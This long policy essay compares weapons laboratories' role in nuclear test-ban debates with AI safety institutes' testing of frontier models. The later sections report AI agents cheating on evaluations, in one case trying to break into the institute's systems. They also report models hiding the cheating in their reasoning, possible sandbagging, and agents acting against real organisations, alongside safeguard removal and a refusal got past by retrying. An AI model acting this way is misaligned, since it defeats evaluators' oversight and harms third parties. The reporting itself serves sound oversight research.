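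The W68 is harder to dismiss. Livermore replaced its decomposing explosive with a more stable one that it had already tested in an early version of the warhead. Some other materials also changed because their suppliers had gone out of business. The rebuilt warhead's yield fell short, and the designers could not explain why. They accepted the lower yield, but told the Navy to keep up certain maintenance procedures that it wanted to relax. Kidder proposed to rely on this kind of remanufacture. Miller and colleagues concluded more generally that nobody can copy an old warhead exactly, because some of the knowledge needed was never in the specifications and was held only by the people on the production line.

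The two sides also read successful tests differently. Kidder set out the results of first tests of new primaries between 1977 and 1986. A primary is the fission trigger that sets off the rest of a hydrogen bomb. Miller and colleagues agreed that designers were good at predicting such results, but said this was misleading because a first version has generous margins and problems arise when engineers trim it to fit a missile. They insisted that there was "no such thing as a 'thoroughly tested' weapon", because a typical design got fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime.

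The laboratory was right that surprises happened, and Kidder was right that most of them revealed little about a frozen stockpile. Neither could settle how much uncertainty a deterrent can bear, because that depends on what a warhead is supposed to do. The government's own requirements created part of the need for testing. For new warheads, the Pentagon ranked size and weight second only to nuclear safety, with reliability further down, and in 1982 it added endurance as a desirable but unranked goal. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that larger, heavier warheads could have made the stockpile less dependent on tests, at a considerable cost in missiles and aircraft.

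Miller and colleagues did not oppose preparing for a ban. They recalled that in 1980 Carter had approved in principle a programme to prepare for one, which would have required more nuclear tests, but never submitted it to Congress for funding. Kidder, a dissenter without a programme of his own, also recommended readiness work, aimed at keeping the materials for remanufacture available. His recommendation changed what the laboratories were supposed to prepare for: Congress soon wrote a readiness programme into law, and U.S. Code's *Nuclear test ban readiness program* closely follows his priorities of inspection, non-explosive testing, and the materials, processes and people needed to rebuild existing warheads.

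### Two explosions, two sets of instruments

While this argument went on in Washington, weapons scientists were doing more useful work in Geneva. The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 was still unratified, and the Reagan administration objected that it could not verify Soviet compliance. The Gnome test had shown that the strength of a distant seismic signal depends on the rock as well as the yield, and near 150 kilotons a modest error in the estimated yield can make a legal test look illegal, or the reverse. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recounts that in 1987 both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to help the diplomats solve this problem.

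The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which Los Alamos had developed. It measures the shock wave close to the explosion, before the geology between the test site and a distant station can distort the signal:

1. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the nuclear device and send electrical pulses down it. The pulses reflect from the far end, and the time they take to return gives the cable's length.
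2. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, so that the echoes return sooner and sooner.
3. The shortening cable shows how far the shock has travelled at each moment. Analysts compare this curve with the curves expected for different yields in that kind of rock.

In the same rock, the distance a shock travels before slowing to a given speed, and the time it takes to get there, both scale roughly with the cube root of the yield. An explosion eight times as powerful produces the same shock twice as far away, after twice as long. The faster the shock is moving at a given distance, the larger the explosion was.

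The method's drawback was that foreigners had to bring equipment right up to a secret device. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported the Soviet government's objection that this might let the United States spy on its designs. The government dropped the political objection in December 1987 and agreed to a trial. On 17 August 1988 the Americans set off an explosion in Nevada with Soviet scientists present, and on 14 September the Soviets did the same near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with Americans present. Each team measured both explosions with its own equipment.

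A Soviet physicist who doubted an American figure could now compare it with his own measurement of the same explosion, which had not been possible during the talks of 1958–59. Reagan said that day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

Negotiators then wrote new verification protocols. The Senate consented unanimously in September 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the treaty's ratification on 11 December to the experiment's success. This is one of the best examples of weapons laboratories helping an agreement. The scientists understood each other's work and could arrange a comparison that no diplomat or academic seismologist could have.

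The laboratories were also helping with a limit they could accept, since a 150-kiloton ceiling left room for most of the tests they wanted. CORRTEX is useless for detecting a secret explosion, because the inspecting country has to know the place and time in advance and have permission to put a cable there. It therefore didn't help with the hard part of verifying a comprehensive ban, which is finding a test that a government has hidden. Some advocates of a full ban complained that Washington had spent years perfecting the verification of the wrong treaty. They blamed the politicians in charge more than the science, which seems fair, since the administration chose which limit to negotiate.

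### Zero yield and what it cost

The end of the Cold War removed most of the demand for new warheads, and in 1992 Congress stopped American testing. Officials then disagreed about what a permanent ban should forbid. Some wanted to keep hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction starts but releases only as much energy as a few pounds of TNT. Others wanted to allow explosions equivalent to up to about 500 tons of TNT.

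The Energy Department put the question to JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who advise the government. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led the study, and Garwin took part, as did people who had built the weapons. John Richter and John Kammerdiener came from weapon design at Los Alamos, Robert Peurifoy had been a vice-president at Sandia, and the Acronym Institute lists Seymour Sack, in a later study, as a former Livermore designer. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) examined every weapon type that the government planned to keep and asked whether tests at various yields would add significantly to confidence in it.

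They concluded that the government could have high confidence in those weapons because of decades of past tests, and that explosions too small to start boosting would be of limited value. Boosting is the step in which a little fusion fuel inside the primary ignites and floods it with neutrons, which multiplies its yield. If boosting falls short, the main part of a hydrogen bomb may not ignite. Miller and colleagues had likewise argued in 1987 that nobody could reliably predict a primary's full performance from a test below a kiloton. This was then an argument against a low threshold, but it became an argument for a threshold of zero once full-sized tests were politically out of reach, because the smaller tests still possible could not show what mattered most, which was whether a primary would perform fully.

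On 4 August 1995, a senator quoted a passage from the report out of context on the Senate floor to argue for $50 million for hydronuclear tests. The Energy Department had not yet cleared the report's summary for release, but it did so that day, so the public could read the rest.

A week later Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the decision ended months of quarrelling within his administration. Clinton (1995) attached conditions to it in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, promising "concrete, specific safeguards", much as Kennedy had done in 1963. The government would pay for a stockpile stewardship programme, keep the laboratories modern and remain able to resume testing. If the secretaries of defence and energy, advised by the laboratory directors, could no longer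 certify a weapon type critical to the deterrent, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty.

Stewardship relies on indirect evidence instead of nuclear tests. Technicians dismantle warheads from the stockpile and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. Physicists test materials and components, and set off chemical explosives around nuclear material in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They use the results in computer simulations, which they check against records of past nuclear tests. Every year the laboratory directors judge whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test, and the secretaries of energy and defense report to the president.

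In 1987 Miller and colleagues wrote that computer calculations might never replace nuclear tests. Eight years later the laboratories accepted a programme built largely on the hope that calculations and experiments together could do so. Computers had improved by then, but the laboratories were also being offered more money. USIA (1999), the US government's information service for foreign audiences, quoted a supporter of the programme who put spending since 1992 at $28 billion.

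Critics called this a payoff. IEER (1996), a research institute that opposed the arms race, complained that the programme would let the country retain a large number of warhead designers indefinitely. The Los Alamos Study Group's *No Serious Problems* pointed out that the Pentagon still required the ability to design and certify new weapons, which is much harder than rebuilding old ones. Kidder, who had argued that the country could do without tests, also objected. In a 1997 *Nature* article, summarised in FAS's *Reports by Ray Kidder*, he wrote that the government's plans had serious flaws and that remanufacturing proven weapons when necessary would have significant advantages.

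The money probably bought the laboratories' consent, at least partly. A director who had warned for years that skilled people would leave if testing stopped was unlikely to support a ban that gave them nothing to do. A cheaper programme of inspection and remanufacture might also have kept the weapons working, but the directors had not endorsed one, and senators would have asked them about it.

### The directors before the Senate

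Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate in 1997. That year, the record of *Senate Hearing 105-267* reprinted Livermore's 1987 report, which argued that nothing could substitute for testing, alongside the Energy Department's account of progress in stewardship, the program meant to replace testing.

On 7 October 1999 the three directors testified at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on whether stewardship could adequately verify the safety and reliability of the deterrent under the treaty (Senate Armed Services Committee, 1999). John Browne of Los Alamos warned in his prepared testimony, *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (1999), that nobody could take the weapons' safety and reliability for granted. USIA described Browne, Bruce Tarter of Livermore and Paul Robinson of Sandia as cautiously optimistic about stewardship but worried about losing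 experienced scientists to retirement.

This was an honest position, since many of the programme's tools were unfinished, but it did not help a president who needed 67 votes. Some senators had already said they wanted certainty. In 1995 one of them, in the Congressional Record, had called "second-class confidence" irresponsible in a first-class nation and said that in the best case testing should continue. By that standard, a director who could certify the stockpile that year but could not promise the same for 2020 strengthened the case against the treaty.

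Other experts on both sides were less cautious. Barker (1999), who had designed nuclear weapons and advised three secretaries of defence, warned the same committee about the risks of relying on stewardship alone in *Statement by Dr. Robert B. Barker*. On the same day, Garwin (1999) urged the Foreign Relations Committee to approve the treaty in *Testimony in Support of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* describes a "wild divergence" in the answers senators heard.

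On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Party politics and doubts about detecting small tests both contributed a lot to the defeat, so it can't be attributed to the directors alone. They had publicly accepted the programme that was supposed to make the treaty safe, but supporters also needed them to say plainly that the programme would work, and they were unwilling to do so.

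### Interest and responsibility

Plenty of circumstantial evidence supports the charge that the laboratories defended testing out of self-interest. Tests brought them money, recruits and interesting work, and for most of this period their leaders said the nation needed tests. The leaders became willing to give up testing at about the time the laboratories got a well-funded alternative.

The record contradicts the cruder charge that the laboratories invented the problems. The Polaris duds were real, and the W80 did fail in the cold after extensive non-nuclear tests had shown nothing wrong. According to Miller and colleagues, a committee that advised the University of California on the laboratories also examined and rejected the accusation that designers had deliberately made weapons that needed testing. The committee's finding carries less weight than it might, because the university held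 the contracts for both laboratories and its president had appointed the committee.

A laboratory director can also be biased towards testing without being dishonest. If he says tests are unnecessary and a warhead turns out not to work, he will be blamed, but if he asks for unnecessary tests, nobody will be able to prove that they were unnecessary. Anyone in his position would lean towards testing and feel he was just being careful. The laboratories' work also changed between 1987 and 1995. In 1987 the government wanted new warheads to counter Soviet defences, and by 1995 it did not, so the laboratories had a different job that was easier to do without tests. Their change of position over those years therefore doesn't show that self-interest was the whole explanation.

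The laboratories' defenders argue that being responsible for the weapons is what qualifies someone to judge them. Miller and colleagues wrote that only "those few experts who are directly responsible for weapon certification" could determine what counted as an adequate programme for dealing with stockpile problems. This is a weak claim about expertise, since Bradbury had been responsible for the stockpile for a quarter of a century and Kidder had access to the same evidence as Miller. The political argument is much stronger, because a president can't reassure the Senate with the judgment of a retired physicist, however distinguished, when the person who signs for the weapons every year disagrees. Clinton had JASON's opinion in 1995, and he still made the directors' continuing confidence a condition of staying in the treaty.

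Outside experts could not replace that assurance, but they could find out how much of it rested on evidence if they had clearances. One of the 15 problem warheads in the 1987 report appears only as "WXX" because its identity was secret, so the public could not check that example. Kidder could check the classified record, and because Congress had asked for him by name, Livermore had to defend its position with facts, many of which it had never published in unclassified form. In 1978, by contrast, the three people who wrote to Carter offered their experience in a letter after the directors had already made their case.

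JASON had a better arrangement than either. Its members could see the test data, several had designed weapons themselves, and their study reached the government while it was still deciding what to ban. The Energy Department paid for the study, so it was not wholly independent, but officials who opposed small tests could now cite people whose competence the laboratories would not dispute.

The senators had nothing comparable when they voted in October 1999. Afterwards the government asked the National Academies to review the main technical objections from the debate, as the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* describes. The committee, which included Garwin and Sack, concluded in 2002 that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without testing, provided it gave the work adequate resources. By then almost three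 years had passed since the vote, and George W. Bush's administration had said it would not ask the Senate to reconsider.

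## Can an institute know the frontier without building the models?

An AI safety institute that examines a frontier model is more like JASON, the group of outside scientists who reviewed the case for small nuclear tests in 1995, than like Livermore. The institute did not build the model, and what it can learn depends largely on what the developer lets it see.

### From asking questions to training a model

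A tester can know a model in six ways, listed here from the shallowest to the deepest:

1. Querying it. Anyone can put questions to a released model and get what an ordinary customer gets, refusals included.
2. Testing it with the safeguards removed. The UK institute, AISI for short, can do this with leading American models. In a report on an incident during its cyber testing, AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour. The US centre has the same kind of access. When the two bodies compared Chinese and American models in July 2026, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, according to CAISI (2026), as the US centre then called itself.
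3. Seeing its reasoning. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work through a task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* quotes the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning, so access can differ even between models from one company. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes the US centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI but does not mention any access to the models' reasoning.
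4. Holding its weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does. Someone who has them can study the model's inner workings and retrain it. Both institutes can get the weights of open-weight models, and AISI has a team whose research partly depends on them. The weights of closed models are private, and outsiders can reach those models only through interfaces that the developers control, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains.
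5. Knowing how it was trained. This covers the data, the computing power, the methods and the attempts that failed. The conflicting accounts of what companies tell the UK institute suggest that it hears something about their methods, but that is a long way from having their records. It has seen some of their internal systems: in July 2026 it reported on attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, to find the monitors' weaknesses.
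6. Having trained one. Neither institute has trained a frontier model.

### An attack in 32 steps

The best evidence for testing comes from cyber security, where success is easy to score because an attacker either reaches the protected data or doesn't. AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines.

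So the institute built a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, for the 32-step attack, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no login details, and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Each model can read and write up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt.

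In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 over all its attempts.

By May the institute had a newer version of Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished in six attempts out of ten. GPT-5.5 finished in three, up from the two The Decoder had reported. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Results on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems, are better evidence of progress.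 The earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed to complete it, and the newer one succeeded in three attempts out of ten.

The weapons laboratories owed much of their authority to their test records, and AISI is now building a record of its own. It can test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same network and score them the same way. Each company can compare its new model with its old ones, but neither could offer a minister a comparison of both companies' models as a neutral party.

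But The Last Ones is an easy target. It has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had been given network access.

### The test that was supposed to last

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review its security. The network simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate from one another, administrators have their own protected workstation, and software monitors the machines for signs of attack. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the target.

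The model's goal was to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results from the institute's technical report of 1 December, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds the number of runs:

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
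|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

News reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took nearly three times as long. Either time is alarming, because AISI had expected the test network to defeat every model released in 2026. On this network, unlike on its earlier ones, the institute also saw models form hypotheses about the defences, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools.

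Some mistakes and omissions in the simulation helped the models. A misconfigured router let them pass as machines inside the network, so they didn't have to break in from outside. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and nobody was watching for intruders. The comparison between models is still sounder than any claim about real companies, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and failed every time.

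Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

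According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards. The model had been on sale for two weeks when the findings appeared.

### Models that need no permission

Institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because the developer gives up control of a model by publishing its weights. Filters and user bans depend on that control, so they no longer work reliably, and a user with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse. An institute therefore doesn't need a company engineer to switch off the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

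But the models that AISI can take apart are roughly half a year behind the closed models it can only run with a company's help. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February 2026 on short cyber tasks and a closed model of November 2025 on simulated networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025.

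The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how quickly they can examine a foreign model. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and the institutes published their results a week later. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test in which the model has to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses to run code from web pages.

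Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting these tasks.

These results were preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a selection of cyber tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was based only on ExploitBench, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights, which let anyone repeat the work without depending on Moonshot.

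CAISI, the US centre, had also assessed an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. American weapons scientists had to judge Soviet bombs from seismic signals and airborne debris, while CAISI could study a rival's model that anyone can download. This great advantage lasts only as long as the rival keeps publishing its models. Models that a company or government withholds are a separate problem.

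### How much a test result proves

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it out. AISI limits each of its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of its limit for a network attack, and the best models' scores were still rising at the higher limit. Better tools or a human directing the model could raise scores further. The institute therefore calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

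This makes testing much better at showing danger than safety. A single successful attack proves that a model can do it, but even after a hundred failures, a user with more money or ingenuity might succeed. Supporters of a test ban faced much the same problem in 1959, when they had to rule out every way of hiding an explosion.

The models can also spoil a test. AISI checked several for cheating, which it defines as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that runs the test. All of them tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one case AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service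 to try to get into the institute's own systems.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and believes that no such cheating inflated the results. But the models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and when testers asked about it, the models called it wrong less than half the time. This checking will probably get harder as models improve.

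A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Weapons laboratories did not face this problem, because a warhead cannot know it is being tested. In an April 2026 summary of its own research, AISI reported that an agent confined to a test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of them, although this finding doesn't show that models are sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

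Realistic tests also carry risks. In the exercise behind its incident report, AISI ran seven models 122 times with internet access, to give them what a capable human attacker has. Some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but less like a real attack.

Cyber security is also the easiest subject to test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on troubleshooting laboratory work. But testers can't responsibly let a model's user finish making a pathogen to see whether it works, so they have to infer the danger from partial tasks.

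### The next model, and the cost of a limit

AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. With the 2.5 million token limit, the institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months (less than threefold growth a year), and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months (nearly sixfold). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

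By then the test was becoming too easy. Only six of the tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI cautions that the curve it fits to past results is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and Zero Energy supports that caution. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so even the most careful testing of it would not have warned anyone that GPT-6 Astra would succeed every time.

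Advising on a limit to training would be harder still. Governments considering a ceiling on the computing power a developer may use to train one model would want to know which abilities developers would give up, whether better data or methods could make up the difference, and what a cheat could gain from a secret training run above the ceiling. Answering these questions requires comparing the results of many training runs, including failed ones, and the companies have those results.

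AISI does know of one important way around such a ceiling, because its own experiments show that a finished model often does better when it gets more computing power during a task. Developers could therefore recover some of the lost ability without training a larger model, and AISI could help estimate how much.

### Former insiders, research and computers

The UK institute can partly make up for what the companies don't tell it by hiring people who used to work for them. AISI says on its home page that its more than 100 technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone who has trained large models knows what to ask and can often tell when an answer is evasive. Hans Bethe drew on the same kind of experience when he argued with Teller over a test ban.

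Bethe could also read the current classified data, whereas a former OpenAI employee has no right to see OpenAI's latest results. The former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. Livermore's weapons designers thought in 1987 that their judgement might last only three to five years without new tests. The period is probably shorter in AI, given that by June an open-weight model had matched February's best closed models on AISI's short cyber tasks.

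The institute also does research on training. In October 2026 it published a study of whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes open-weight protein models safer. The method worked, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training. Earlier research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that attackers could corrupt a model through its training data more easily than experts had believed. AISI also funds 60 outside projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

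The institute learns from this research how training shapes a model. But a specialised protein model is very different from GPT-6.2 Astra, and only a frontier developer can check whether a finding holds at the largest scale.

AISI also cites its "substantial" computing resources and its priority access to top models. Testing takes little computing by industry standards. At the median price, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000. Computing resources that suffice for testing can be far too small to train a frontier model but still support a good deal of research on smaller ones.

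A company might reveal more if it could do so without giving away its secrets. In March 2026 the US centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods work, a company could let an institute check a claim about its data without handing the data over. The institute would learn more about training that way than from another test of a finished model, although the company would still have to agree.

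### What testing equips an institute to do

Testing helps most with one of the five tasks, developing ways to check a limit, provided the limit concerns what a model can do. Governments could, for example, agree to require special safeguards before anyone releases a model that can solve Zero Energy. AISI already has the test and the scores of several models, and the British and American bodies have shown that they can evaluate a model together. A limit on computing power would need other methods, because a test score doesn't show how much computing went into training. Eisenhower once considered banning only the tests that scientists could detect, and governments might similarly prefer limits that institutes can measure.

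Testers could also staff negotiations, to explain what a proposed threshold means and challenge false claims about a model's abilities. After an agreement, they could give their government some assurance by measuring how far rivals' models had advanced, as they did with Kimi K3. That assurance would be weaker than a laboratory director's annual judgement on the stockpile, because it would cover only the models testers could get and would give only a lower bound on those models' abilities.

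AI safety institutes have only partial inside knowledge of frontier models. They can tell a government what dangers a limit might prevent, but they are least prepared to advise on what it would sacrifice. The government would have to ask the companies about that, and the companies have an interest in the answer, as Lawrence and Teller did when they told Eisenhower about clean bombs.

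## What happens when a company or a foreign government withholds a model?

An AI safety institute can test a closed model only if the developer provides access. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The institute had no power of its own to restore access, which returned in October after a minister lobbied for it.

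### What the agreements promise

At a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised to let government experts test their newest models before release. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, several of them unreleased, according to a Russian version of a TIME article, ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025). The institute rarely published the results or said whether the companies had acted on them.

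The government has since signed memoranda of understanding with developers, which record what the parties intend to do but are not legally binding. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents the February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic as an agreement on "AI opportunities to help grow the economy". Ministers who want a company's investment as well as its models have an extra reason to avoid a public quarrel if it withholds a model.

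The US centre made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Edwards reports that by then the government had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements are voluntary, so a company can leave, and a new administration can renegotiate the terms.

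The developer decides what to submit, how long before release, in what version and with how much of the model's reasoning visible. It also decides what to do about the findings. At a parliamentary hearing on 13 October 2026, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could halt a model's training or release if British intelligence agencies or the institute warned of a danger. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if one of them produced convincing evidence. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports their caveat that a developer can't always switch off a model that another company hosts. A bigger gap in the promise is that the company judges whether the evidence is convincing, and the institute can't produce any about a model it has never had access to.

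A refusal is also hard for outsiders to notice. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind gave to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models under test, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. This discretion probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it means Parliament may learn of a refusal only through the press.

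Companies also benefit from cooperating. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers would much rather learn about these from a government tester than from a criminal. Mutual benefit had been enough to keep companies cooperating for three years, as long as their own government did not object.

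### September and October 2026

The institute had been getting access to models through goodwill. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, The Star reported. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

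But that month the US government also temporarily barred foreigners from using the two models, and British politicians began to worry. In July Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that Britain risked having its access cut off "at the whim of its partners", according to the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

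When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic had left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same week, after the institute had tested it.

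The Financial Times made the story public on or shortly before 9 September, reporting alarm inside the government and the institute. An unnamed British source told the paper that national security officials feared a new trend. Some in Whitehall suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody had confirmed this at that point. In the Commons on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report. Burnham agreed that AI posed "risks to our national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, while the Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested Astra.

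In a letter that month to the Commons business committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, also acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He added that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which implied that it still saw some of the most important models but no longer all of them. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had already complained on 7 September that the committee had asked to meet the institute in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when its members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

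On 23 September Britain's Foreign Secretary told the UN Security Council that the institute worked "hand in glove with the United States" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Politico published its report the next day. CNA notes that it relied on two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and someone familiar with the matter. They said the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, had made the request. On 25 September an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

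The American official said the White House wanted to review new models and secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg, in an article carried by Business Standard, described it as a change of policy. Both could be accurate if an informal practice had recently become stricter.

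The concern behind the request is serious. A model that finds flaws in software can find them in American government systems, so it makes sense to limit who has it until someone has fixed them. Evaluation carries risks too. In the UK institute's own tests, some agents with internet access had acted against real organisations. But these are much stronger reasons to keep a model from customers than from a small team in an allied government that had already handled earlier Mythos models. Britain also has systems to secure, and its testers can't warn anyone about a model they haven't seen.

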